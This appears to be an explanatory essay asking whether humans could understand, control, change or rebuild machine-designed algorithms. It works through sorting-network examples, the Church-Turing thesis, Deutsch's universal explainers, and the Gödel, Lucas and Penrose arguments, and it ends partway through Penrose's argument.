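# Whether humans can understand and redesign algorithms that machines have designed

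## What would it mean to understand, change or rebuild an algorithm designed by a machine?

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that turns inputs into outputs. Methods for doing long division and sorting names alphabetically are examples. For most of history, people devised every algorithm and could usually explain what each step was for. Computers can now design algorithms too. People specify a goal and a way to score attempts, and the computer tries candidates until one scores well enough. This can produce an algorithm whose steps no person had thought of, and sometimes nobody knows why they work.

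Some people hold that it makes no lasting difference whether a machine designed an algorithm, because human designers, given enough time, could understand, control, modify or rebuild anything a machine comes up with. Others answer that this is true only of an idealised human with unlimited memory, patience and lifespan. Much of the disagreement depends on what "understand", "control", "modify" and "rebuild" mean, what "anything" includes, and how long "enough time" is.

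### Algorithms and programs

Before electronic computers existed, logicians had a precise notion of an algorithm, which they call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a human being can carry it out with only paper and pencil, "in practice or in principle"; and following it requires no insight or ingenuity.

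A procedure that a person could carry out in principle may be far too long to carry out in practice. The encyclopedia's example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is true regardless of which of its parts are true. Each additional part doubles the number of rows, so a formula with twenty parts needs over a million.

The last condition, that carrying out an algorithm takes no insight, matters most for machine-designed algorithms. The introductory text *Quantum Computation* concludes from it that all the creative effort goes into finding the algorithm. When a machine finds the algorithm, perhaps no person has made that effort.

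An algorithm is also not quite the same thing as a program. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the example of a professor who teaches one algorithm to a class, whose students then write different programs for it. The paper defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that implement it. The word is also used more loosely, and *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) criticizes its use for quite different objects depending on context. A commenter on the online essay *AI is not enough* distinguishes two meanings: a technique that provably does some known task, and any process that someone can describe. The commenter puts unintelligible code in the second category until somebody learns what it does and why it works. Only this broader sense includes algorithms that nobody understands yet. In that sense, an algorithm is machine-designed if a search, training or code-writing system, rather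 than a person, chose its steps.

### How machines produce algorithms

The simplest way for a machine to design an algorithm is to search over programs. People choose the permitted steps and a test, and a computer tries combinations of the steps and discards those that fail. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, searched short sequences of processor instructions in this way. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (Liu, 2026) reports that some of the sorting routines AlphaDev found were added to a standard C++ library.

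Simulated evolution is a search that breeds new candidates from earlier ones. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) describes the method of computer scientist John Koza, which starts with about half a million random programs, each an attempt at the problem. The programs die off, mutate and crossbreed until one solves the problem or nearly does. In 1995, Hugues Juillé used simulated evolution to find the smallest procedure of its type then known for sorting 13 items.

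Training a neural network looks different, because the form of the program stays fixed and only its numbers change. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, usually start out random. A training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that large models trained on internet data show abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated.

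Finally, a language model (a neural network trained on text) can write a program directly. People often combine this with evolution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes variants of existing programs, a fixed evaluator runs and scores each one, and the higher-scoring programs become parents of the next round.

In all four cases, people write the procedure that designs the algorithm. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists what people supply to AlphaEvolve: task instructions, initial code and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then produces the final code, and a person can know all three inputs without knowing why that code works.

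People wrote the training program and can explain it line by line, but the weights of a trained model came out of running that program. Opening the model shows every multiplication but not what any of them is for. An article at Mises Wire, the web magazine of the Mises Institute, doesn't make this distinction. It calls it odd to say that we cannot understand a thing we made, when we can open a trained model and look at the flow of information. Whether further analysis can supply the reasons for the multiplications is a separate and partly experimental question.

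A person can know a good deal about an algorithm that a search produced while knowing very little about why the search arrived at it. Liu's work on Shellsort is an example. Shellsort is a sorting method that compares items far apart first and then closer together, and its one open design choice is the list of distances, or gaps. Liu wrote a search procedure with a scoring rule and eight kinds of edit that turn one candidate program into another. A neural network with about 1.1 million weights learned which edits to propose. The search picked a gap rule that, after some tuning of its first few values, begins 1, 3, 8, 20, 47 and grows by a factor of about 2.33 each time from 1,416 onward. The rule runs without the network. Liu also offers a proof, which doesn't use the network, of how slow the rule can get in the worst case after adding some extra gaps too large for any real run to reach.

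### Five things a person might do with an algorithm

*Following* an algorithm means carrying out its steps correctly by hand, whether or not one knows why they work. *Understanding* it means knowing why it gives its results, well enough to predict what a change to it would do. *Controlling* it means keeping its behaviour within chosen limits, if necessary by stopping it. *Modifying* it means changing it so that its behaviour changes only as intended. *Reconstructing* it means producing an algorithm that does the same work, either by copying the original's behaviour or by working from an understanding of the original.

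People often follow an algorithm without understanding it, and the logicians' definition of an algorithm guarantees that this is possible. In the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, one participant says that as a kindergartner he could have learned every symbol manipulation that Boolean logic requires, but he would not have known why he was doing any of it or been able to work out a rule he had forgotten. People also often understand an algorithm they cannot control. For example, an engineer may know exactly how a program works but have no access to the computer that runs it.

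Understanding and rebuilding are more closely related. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) cites Donald Knuth's criterion that a person does not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. This is reasonable as a necessary condition for understanding but not as a sufficient one, because a person can copy what an algorithm does without any idea of how it does it.

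### Sorting four items

A small example shows the difference between understanding, changing and rebuilding an algorithm. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2014), in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)*, study sorting by compare-and-swap steps that are fixed in advance. The step (1,2) compares the items in places 1 and 2 and swaps them if the larger one comes first. A list of such steps that sorts every possible input is called a sorting network.

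For three items, the list (1,2), (2,3), (1,2) works. The first two steps move the largest item to the end, wherever it started, and the third puts the other two in order. For four items, the steps (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) likewise move the largest to the end, and the three-item list then sorts the rest, for a total of six steps.

A computer search does better. The program that Codish and colleagues wrote starts from an empty list, adds one step in every possible way, and discards each partial list that another makes redundant. On four places it keeps one list after one step, three after two, four after three, two after four, and after five steps a single one, which sorts. One five-step list is

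(1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3).

People knew long before this program ran that five steps are enough for four items, but anyone who sees the list of steps without an explanation is in the same position as someone looking at a new algorithm designed by a machine.

If the starting order is 2, 4, 1, 3, the first two steps change nothing. Step (1,3) gives 1, 4, 2, 3, step (2,4) gives 1, 3, 2, 4, and step (2,3) gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Carrying out the steps in this way is following the algorithm. A person could do the same for all 24 starting orders and would then know that the steps sort any four different items, without having any idea why.

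The first two steps order each pair, so the smallest item must be in place 1 or 3 and the largest in place 2 or 4. Step (1,3) then puts the smallest first, and step (2,4) puts the largest last. Only the middle two can still be in the wrong order, and step (2,3) fixes that. Someone who understands why the steps work, rather than only following them, can predict that without the last step the ends will be right but the middle may not be. The middle two end up in the wrong order in 16 of the 24 possible starting orders, whenever the two original pairs overlap in size.

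Suppose we want to modify the algorithm so that the items come out in descending order. Reversing every step, so that the larger item goes to the earlier place, works because the explanation still holds with "smallest" and "largest" exchanged. Reversing only the last step fails, because four different items then always come out in the order smallest, third smallest, second smallest, largest. But a person who doesn't understand the steps can also get a descending list by running them unchanged and reading the result backwards, so a successful modification is weak evidence of understanding.

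Controlling an algorithm requires even less understanding. Three comparisons between neighbours show whether a list of four items is in order. A user who checks every output this way can discard any that is out of order, regardless of what the steps were and who or what chose them.

A person can reconstruct a sorting algorithm by copying its results or by understanding how it works. A copyist can write down the right output for each of the 24 orders and look answers up from then on. Someone who understands the five steps can rebuild that table from the idea behind them, which is to order the items in pairs, find the smallest and largest items, and then sort what is left. They can also apply the idea to longer lists. For six items, it takes three steps to order the pairs, four to find the smallest and largest, and five to sort the remaining four. The total is twelve, which Codish and colleagues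 give as the smallest possible number. For eight items, the same idea takes 22 steps, where the smallest possible number is 19. The 19-step network must therefore use something beyond this idea, and a person who wants to understand it has to start again.

We can also ask why no list of four steps can sort four items. Each step either swaps two items or leaves them alone, so four steps allow at most 16 patterns of swaps, but the 24 starting orders each need a different pattern. For nine items, the same count rules out only lists of 18 steps or fewer, while the best known network has 25. Codish and colleagues had to run an exhaustive search to show that 24 steps are too few. The search took a little over a week on a cluster running up to 288 threads at once, then less than 12 hours more on the 914,444 partial lists that remained.

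### The claim and its qualifiers

The strong claim is that human designers, given enough time, could understand, control, modify or reconstruct any algorithm a machine designs. It leaves open which of these abilities is meant, along with four other questions.

| Open matter | Harder to satisfy | Easier to satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which algorithms | any algorithm whatever | most of the useful ones |
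| Who | one person | all of humanity |
| With what help | unaided, or with pencil and paper | with computers and other tools |
| How long | the time actually available | unlimited time |

Whether a person can understand, change or rebuild a machine-designed algorithm can depend on a single condition, such as which tools are allowed. Sorting networks are an example, and machine search for better ones continues. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) reports computer-found networks that sort 27 and 28 items in 13 rounds of simultaneous steps instead of 14. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried and failed to shorten the 180-step record network for 31 items. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts any list of the same length, so the agent's checker only had to test all 2³¹ such lists, which took 8 to 15 seconds. A person doing one step a second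 without sleep would need about twelve thousand years. A person can therefore confirm that the network sorts by trying every case with a computer, but could do so by hand only with unlimited time.

Whether "humans" means one person or all of humanity matters for the nine-item search. Suppose 914,444 people each took one surviving partial list and, with enough time, confirmed that no completion of it sorts nine items in 24 steps. Together they would finish the last stage of the proof, though each could vouch for only one case. Humanity would then know that 24 steps are too few, but whether it would understand why depends on whether a group can understand something that no member does.

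The claim that humans can understand machine-designed algorithms depends on which algorithms it covers. A machine could easily produce an algorithm that answers each of a million questions from a table of random digits. Nobody could explain why entry 500,000 is a 7, because there is no reason. Either the claim fails for this algorithm, or understanding it means only having the table. Restricting the claim to useful algorithms mostly excludes such cases.

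People who seem to contradict each other are sometimes just assuming different standards of understanding, tools or time limits. The physicist David Deutsch, quoted at length in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, holds that humans can explain anything that can be explained, given computers, pencil and paper, and no time limit. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) takes the opposing side but uses a much stricter standard, calling a system incomprehensible if no human could *completely* understand a fully accurate explanation of certain of its decisions. It also suggests that each algorithm requires a minimum level of intelligence to design or understand, and speculates that a student below some IQ could be shown incapable of understanding a particular one. This conjecture isn't backed by measurement and concerns a single unaided mind, so Deutsch could accept it and still argue that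 the student could understand the algorithm with a computer's help. Even if both sides assumed the same standard and resources, they would still disagree about whether some explanations would remain beyond humans however much paper, computing power and time they had.

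## Why might a human with enough time be able to understand any algorithm?

The case for the strong claim starts from a fact about computers: one simple kind of machine can run every algorithm, and a person with paper can do whatever that machine does. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. A universal Turing machine can run any algorithm.
2. A person with enough paper and time can imitate a universal Turing machine by hand.
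3. So a person can follow any algorithm.
4. Anyone who can follow an algorithm can, in time, understand it.
5. Anyone who understands an algorithm can change or rebuild it.

The part about following is close to mathematics and hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about the move from following to understanding.

### The universal machine

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described what are now called Turing machines. Each has a tape divided into squares, a device that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next.

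One very small Turing machine starts on the last digit of a row of 0s and 1s. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. It turns 1011 into 1100. Anyone who can tell a 0 from a 1 can do this with a pencil. Someone who knows binary notation will also see that the machine adds one, since 1011 is eleven and 1100 is twelve.

A universal Turing machine has a fixed set of rules. A person writes another machine's rule table on its tape, followed by that machine's data. The universal machine then repeats a short routine: read the current symbol in the data, find the matching rule in the table, carry it out, and record the other machine's new state and position. With the three rules above on its tape, it adds one. With a different table, it sorts names or plays chess. A person can follow the same routine with the table on one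 sheet of paper and the data on another.

With enough time, a person could also carry out a machine-designed algorithm by hand. Running a trained neural network takes only school arithmetic on numbers with a limited number of digits. Liu's Shellsort network has 1.1 million weights, so a person who used each weight once, at a minute per multiplication, would need about two years without sleep. They would get the same answer as the computer if they rounded as it does and made no mistakes.

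### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The person is assumed to work by rote with paper and pencil and, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, never to get bored, die or run out of paper. The main evidence for the thesis is that logicians defined calculation by rule in several very different ways, and every definition picked out the same functions. Turing thought that all arguments for the thesis were fundamentally appeals to intuition, but the philosopher Saul Kripke and others have since argued that it can be proved.

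According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute by following fixed rules. The argument for human understanding depends on the converse, that a person can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. This is easy to show, because a Turing machine's rule table is already a list of instructions that a person could follow.

The thesis also doesn't imply that a Turing machine can match every possible machine. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary machine that does each step in half the time of the one before, and so finishes infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first. It could calculate things that neither a Turing machine nor a person working by rote could. But nobody has built one, and programs for ordinary digital computers consist of steps that a person could do on paper. So it's safe to say that a person could follow any algorithm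 run on the machines people actually use.

People often go further and conclude that the human mind is itself equal to a universal machine. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives this as the reason some experts consider human-level intelligence special, and notes that it assumes a human with infinite resources. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in December 2025, describing brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, whose architecture can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He was responding to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had called the generality of human intelligence an illusion. LeCun's example was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves.

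Chess is a poor example for LeCun's side if we allow unlimited time, because paper can supply the memory a person lacks. But Hassabis goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis when he moves from running every program to learning everything computable. The thesis is about what a person can compute without any insight or understanding, so it doesn't establish how much that person could understand.

The Church–Turing thesis also doesn't tell us that minds are computers. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that the thesis does nothing to support that view, which he treats as an empirical hypothesis. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle makes the more limited claim that some mental abilities, such as long division, are algorithmic, and that a computer can carry out the same algorithm he uses for it. Whether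 coming to understand something is also algorithmic is a separate question.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch applies the argument to explanation as well as calculation. He argues that people are universal explainers, who can explain anything that can be explained. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

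Deutsch considers two reasons why another mind might understand something that we cannot. Our brains may be too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can supply what is missing, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Or we may lack some other kind of ability, which no amount of automation could replace. Deutsch says this second idea amounts to claiming that the world isn't explicable, and he calls it an appeal to the supernatural. He thinks that if we accept a realm that only superhumans can explain, we might as well have kept the Greek myths.

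In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Deutsch said that the brain can run any program, within limits of speed and memory, and that people can add to both. If some being had a brain part for mathematical insight that we lack, that part would still have to communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job, and a person fitted with the device would gain the insight.

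This assumes that a computer can imitate any piece of a brain, which is a claim about physics. Deutsch himself proposed a similar principle in 1985, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this principle is completely different from what Turing claimed.

Even if the physics is right, an algorithm could be explicable without being explicable to humans. Two machines might exchange explanations of it that no person could grasp, without anything supernatural being involved. Deutsch can reply that people could augment themselves with whatever those machines have. But a person who understood the algorithm this way would have a brain unlike any human brain so far, and might be unable to explain the algorithm to anyone without the same augmentation.

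Deutsch accepts that no experiment could prove his view wrong. He holds it because he thinks each proposed barrier is a bad explanation, since people assert the limit without explaining what causes it. In mathematics, by contrast, there are proofs that certain questions are undecidable. It is fair to ask anyone who claims to know of a barrier to explain what causes it. But the lack of an explanation doesn't show that there are no barriers, and someone who merely doubts that humans are universal explainers doesn't have to identify one.

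Deutsch's claim is also narrower than the claim that humans could understand any algorithm. He told the journalist John Horgan that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" (*Is Science Infinite?*, Scientific American). The algorithm that looks up random digits has no explanation to find, so Deutsch could be right about people even if they can't understand every algorithm.

### The universal learner

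Some people also argue that the human brain is a universal learner, meaning that a motivated person with enough time and the right tools can learn anything that any mind can learn. On this view, if nobody can grasp a concept, it is because the concept is too big to hold in mind all at once, and people can get around this with notes or a computer. They say that minds changed in kind somewhere between honeybees and humans, which brought complex language, mathematics and abstraction. A superintelligent machine might think faster and remember more, but it would not differ from humans in kind, because humans can already learn anything that it can.

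Such sudden jumps do happen, as in Deutsch's example of number notation. Some systems have a largest number that people can write without inventing new symbols, while ten digits and a rule about their places are enough to write every whole number. But "universal" always means universal for some range of things, and a notation that covers every whole number doesn't automatically cover fractions. Turing said exactly which range his machine covers and proved that it does, but nobody has done this for the human brain as a learner.

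One objection is that an ant's brain might be universal too. Very simple systems can imitate a Turing machine if they have enough memory, so an ant's nerve cells, suitably arranged, could perhaps run any program, yet ants don't learn algebra. Those who believe humans are universal learners reply that this ability comes from human software, not hardware. People can learn what a universal machine is and how to imitate one, and in fact came up with the idea themselves, but nobody can teach it to an ant.

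This answers the objection about the ant, but it implies that a brain could be capable of running every program and still be unable to learn most things. The universal Turing machine then no longer supports the conclusion that humans can understand any algorithm, and we need other evidence that human software is universal. The fact that people invented the Turing machine is weak evidence, because it is one of the simplest devices in mathematics and understanding it doesn't mean understanding everything it can run.

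Defenders also say that there doesn't seem to be anything a determined human couldn't eventually grasp. But if there were, it's unclear what we would notice, since nobody could describe the idea they were missing. Algorithms are an unusually good test case because people can see that an algorithm works without knowing why, so they could notice one that nobody had managed to explain. Finding one still wouldn't settle the matter, because somebody might explain it later.

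### Following without understanding

The Ackermann function turns two whole numbers into a third, using three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1), when m is above 0
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)), when both are above 0

A person can compute the Ackermann function A(2, 2) by applying its rules 27 times, which gives 7. The values grow quickly. A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(5, 5) has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. With unlimited paper and time, the same person could compute A(5, 5) too, but they would have no idea what the result meant.

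Someone who studies the rules instead of calculating each value can find formulas for the results. When m is 1, raising n by one raises the result by one, so A(1, n) is n + 2. When m is 2, each step adds two, so A(2, n) is 2n + 3. When m is 3, each step doubles the last result and adds three, so A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. Each row of the table comes from repeating the operation of the row before.

This person can also predict what happens if we change the first rule from n + 1 to n + 2. The old row for m = 1 was already n + 2, and the same rules build each later row from the one before it, so the whole table shifts by one row. The new A(5, 5) is the old A(6, 5). The person with the notebook could discover this only by doing both calculations, and wouldn't know why the answers agreed. Predicting it doesn't require calculating either number, so a person can understand an algorithm without following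 it all the way through.

Rees makes a similar point in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), arguing that being computable isn't the same as being "conceptually graspable". His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape. A computer can easily draw it from a short rule, but nobody given the rule could visualise the result. The example doesn't fully support his conclusion, since a person who can't picture the shape may still know a good deal about why the rule produces it. Deutsch nevertheless accepts the distinction. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could still write it down and understand its properties.

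In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. The person receives questions in Chinese, matches the shapes against the rules, and produces answers that a fluent speaker might have written. Searle was arguing against the idea that a computer understands language just because it runs the right program. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Both sides agree that the person doesn't, despite following the rules perfectly. The reply also challenges the idea that tools can always fill the gap in a person's understanding, since a person and a computer might together understand an algorithm that the person did not.

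Even if following an algorithm isn't the same as understanding it, a person who can follow one can experiment with it. They can try unusual inputs, leave out a step, or guess why a step is there and test the guess. With enough time, they may guess correctly.

A person with unlimited time wouldn't need good guesses to find an explanation of an algorithm. They could write out every possible text in order of length, starting with the single letters, and they would eventually write down the explanation if it fits into a finite text. They would then have to recognise it among the nonsense. If the explanation is a proof in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, checking it takes only patience, and afterwards the person knows that the algorithm works. They may still not understand why it works, just as a student can verify every line of a proof and miss the point of it.

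Similarly, someone can own a universal machine without knowing what to run on it. A monkey with an arbitrarily fast universal computer couldn't use it to get bananas, because somebody has to write the program first. This weakens any analogy between universal computers and universal explainers, because a computer runs programs that come from outside, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation itself.

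A person can sometimes rebuild an algorithm without any explanation of it. With unlimited time, they could find a 19-step sorting network for eight items by testing every list of 19 steps. But even a complete explanation may not let them change an algorithm in a particular way. For example, someone who knows exactly why the five-step network sorts four items still cannot cut it to four steps, because no four-step network can sort four items.

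### Differences between people

If humans are universal explainers, presumably nearly every human is one. Patel asked Deutsch whether the 21 to 24 percent of Americans who scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could learn about quantum computing. Patel described people at that level as unable to find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

Deutsch said yes. He accepted that brain damage can put a person below the line, but argued that if the figure is 24 percent, the cause can't be hardware. He thought these people lack software, meaning the knowledge and habits of thought that come with a culture. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. When some of his own relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak.

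Patel said that in twin studies, the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that such studies can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond, without realising it, to something about the child's appearance that twins share. Patel objected that unrelated adoptive parents would all have to be reacting to this trait, yet researchers haven't found it.

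Patel makes the stronger case about IQ, since Deutsch offers only a possibility, but Deutsch's claim could be true even if Patel is right about IQ. If some people are born with quicker minds or better memories, they will need less time to reach an explanation, and his claim puts no limit on time. A healthy person who could *never* understand something would be a counterexample, but a literacy survey can't identify one because it records only what people can do now. But hardly any failure to learn could count against Deutsch, because he can always attribute it to culture or a lack of interest.

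It is hard to draw a line between people who are universal explainers and people who aren't. Any IQ cutoff looks arbitrary, because if someone with an IQ of 70 isn't a universal explainer, we can ask about 80, and then 90. Deutsch avoids choosing a number by counting everyone without serious brain defects, but he conceded to Patel that people just above and just below the line don't differ much. He also guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, so for him the line depends on the program a brain runs, not on the species.

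The alternative is that the ability to explain comes in degrees, with no point at which it is complete. Many people who can't follow relativity can explain everyday events, which looks like a partial ability, although Deutsch would say that they could learn relativity if they wanted to and had the time. If their ability is partial, physicists who understand relativity may only have more of it, and some machine might have more still.

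## What do idealised models of human intelligence assume?

An idealised human is a model of a person with some real limits removed, such as someone who understands an algorithm after studying it for ten thousand years. Sometimes removing a limit only lets a person use an existing ability on larger problems. Someone who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper can multiply thirty-digit numbers with more paper, and it seems right to say that they already knew how. In other cases, removing a limit creates an ability that nobody has ever had.

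In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is their knowledge of their language, from their performance, which also depends on memory, attention and slips. Most listeners can't make sense of "The clerk the auditor the bank hired questioned resigned." With a pencil, they can work out that the bank hired the auditor, the auditor questioned the clerk, and the clerk resigned. They can do this without learning any new English, so their initial failure was one of performance.

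Defenders of the strong claim can likewise say that people have the competence to understand all algorithms and that only their performance falls short. But they need an argument for removing each limit. A reasonable test is whether real people who get more of the missing resource do better using only what they already know.

### Turing's human calculator

When Turing wrote about computing in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did sums. In passages reprinted in *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989), he asks what such a person can do in one step. The person writes in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. They use a limited number of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look almost exactly alike. They have a limited number of states of mind for the same reason, and they can take in only so many squares at a glance. For example, a reader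 who meets Theorem 157767733443477 twice in a long paper has to compare the two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil.

Turing modelled a person calculating. He removed the limits on paper and time and assumed that the person makes no mistakes, but he kept the limits on what a person can read and hold in mind. *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2020) presents this as an example of good modelling, because Turing dropped only what was irrelevant to calculating.

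Turing also explained why a limited memory doesn't matter. A person following an algorithm can do one step, write a note about how to continue, then leave and forget everything, because the note and the symbols on the paper determine the next step. A different person could therefore take over. A long line of clerks, each doing one step and passing on the note, would get the same result as one clerk who lived for a million years, so removing the limit on lifespan doesn't change the ability to follow an algorithm.

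The logician Emil Post independently published a similar model in the same year. His worker moves along a row of boxes, marking them, erasing marks and checking whether a box is marked. Post wanted the model to be faithful to human psychology as well as logically powerful. He regarded the idea that such models capture all calculation as a hypothesis about the limits of *Homo sapiens*, and thought people should keep checking it.

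Both models are about following an algorithm, not understanding it.

### Can people remove their own mistakes?

If a careful person has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, their chance of completing a million steps without a mistake is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 in 10⁴⁴. Using each weight in Liu's Shellsort network once takes roughly a million steps.

They can do better by doing each step three times and keeping the answer that comes up at least twice. If p is the chance of a mistake in one attempt, the majority can be wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 100 million. Over a million steps, this gives 0.03 expected failures, so the whole calculation is right with probability e⁻⁰·⁰³, or about 97%. Doing each step five times raises this to 99.999%.

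This ignores mistakes in comparing the answers. If one comparison in 10,000 also goes wrong, the probability of success falls back to about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Three clerks with separate notebooks can solve this problem. Before each step, every clerk looks at all three notebooks, takes the majority entry, and does the next step in their own. If one clerk slips, the other two outvote them in the next round. Each clerk can slip in either the comparison or the step, but the calculation fails only if two clerks slip in the same round. Three clerks finish correctly about 89% of the time, and five would do so 99.99% of the time. Enough patient people working together can therefore get close to meeting Turing's assumption of no mistakes.

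Repeating the steps corrects mistakes only if the mistakes are independent. Someone who believes that seven eights are 54 will write 54 three times, and so will colleagues who learned from the same faulty table. Suppose that only one mistake in a hundred is shared in this way. A million steps will then contain about one shared mistake on average, which repetition can't remove, so the probability of a correct result can't rise above e⁻¹, or about 37%. If all the mistakes are shared, repeating the steps doesn't improve the result.

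Mathematicians do make shared mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) in 1879, and that it was accepted until Percy Heawood refuted it in 1890. A wrong axiom can be harder to detect than a wrong proof, because people accept axioms for their plausibility rather than deriving them. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his account of arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that one of its axioms leads to a contradiction.

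There is no known limit on how long such discoveries could take. Hazen (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis vs The Turing Thesis*, points out that some contradictions might appear only in deductions too long to write down in the physical universe. If we assume that people would eventually correct every mistake, we must also assume they have unlimited space as well as unlimited time.

### Gödel's ideal mathematician

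In a 1951 lecture, the logician Kurt Gödel discussed what a human mathematician could prove in principle. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. Such a system also can't prove its own consistency.

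Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out what Gödel concluded from this:

1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly the statements that the ideal mathematician can prove.
2. The ideal mathematician proves only truths, so the machine does too.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a truth that the machine can't prove. The machine can't disprove it either, because it proves only truths.
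4. The ideal mathematician therefore can't prove or disprove it.

So either no machine matches the ideal mathematician, or there are mathematical questions that even the ideal mathematician can never settle, or both. Gödel called this claim, now known as Gödel's disjunction, a "mathematically established fact". He believed that no machine matches the mind and that the mind can settle every mathematical question, but he didn't think he could prove either belief.

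If some machine matches the ideal mathematician, the ideal mathematician can never prove that everything the machine produces is true. Such a proof would also show that the machine is consistent, which the machine itself can't prove, so the two wouldn't match. There would then be an algorithm that people could follow indefinitely without ever being able to prove it reliable. Gödel added that a mind like this would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning" and would mistake that inability for boundlessness. If he is right, people's impression that nothing is beyond them isn't good evidence that their minds are unlimited.

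The ideal mathematician has far fewer limits than Turing's calculator. In Koellner's version, they know every truth of elementary logic, even though most of these truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. They also know everything that follows from what they know, they are never wrong, and whenever they know something, they know that they know it. Koellner doubts that this idealisation is justified, but he grants it to see whether it would help those who think that the mind surpasses every machine. He finds that Gödel's disjunction follows from these assumptions, but work by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson shows that they do not imply that the mind surpasses every machine.

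The result also depends on how we state the two halves of Gödel's disjunction. Koellner compares only the theorems that the mathematician and the machine produce, whereas Gödel sometimes wrote about whether the mind can be reduced to the brain. Avron (2020) lists many published versions and concludes that no two are really equivalent.

### Lucas, Penrose and the machine we might be

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that the mind isn't a machine. Suppose somebody claims that Lucas's mind is a particular machine. The machine corresponds to a formal system, and the system has a "Gödel sentence", which in effect states that the system can't prove it. If the system is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas can see that the sentence is true, but the machine can't prove it, so he isn't that machine. Adding the sentence to the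 machine as a new axiom doesn't help, because that creates a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

But Lucas must know that the machine is consistent to see that the sentence is true. The machine can also prove that *if* it is consistent, the sentence is true. Lucas adds only confidence that the machine is consistent, and if he is the machine, that is confidence in his own consistency.

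The physicist Roger Penrose tried to avoid this problem in 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia gives his argument in a form due to the philosopher David Chalmers:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound. I also know that F stays sound if I add the supposition that I am F. Call the enlarged system F′.
3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
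4. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence, although on this supposition F′ captures what I can know.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

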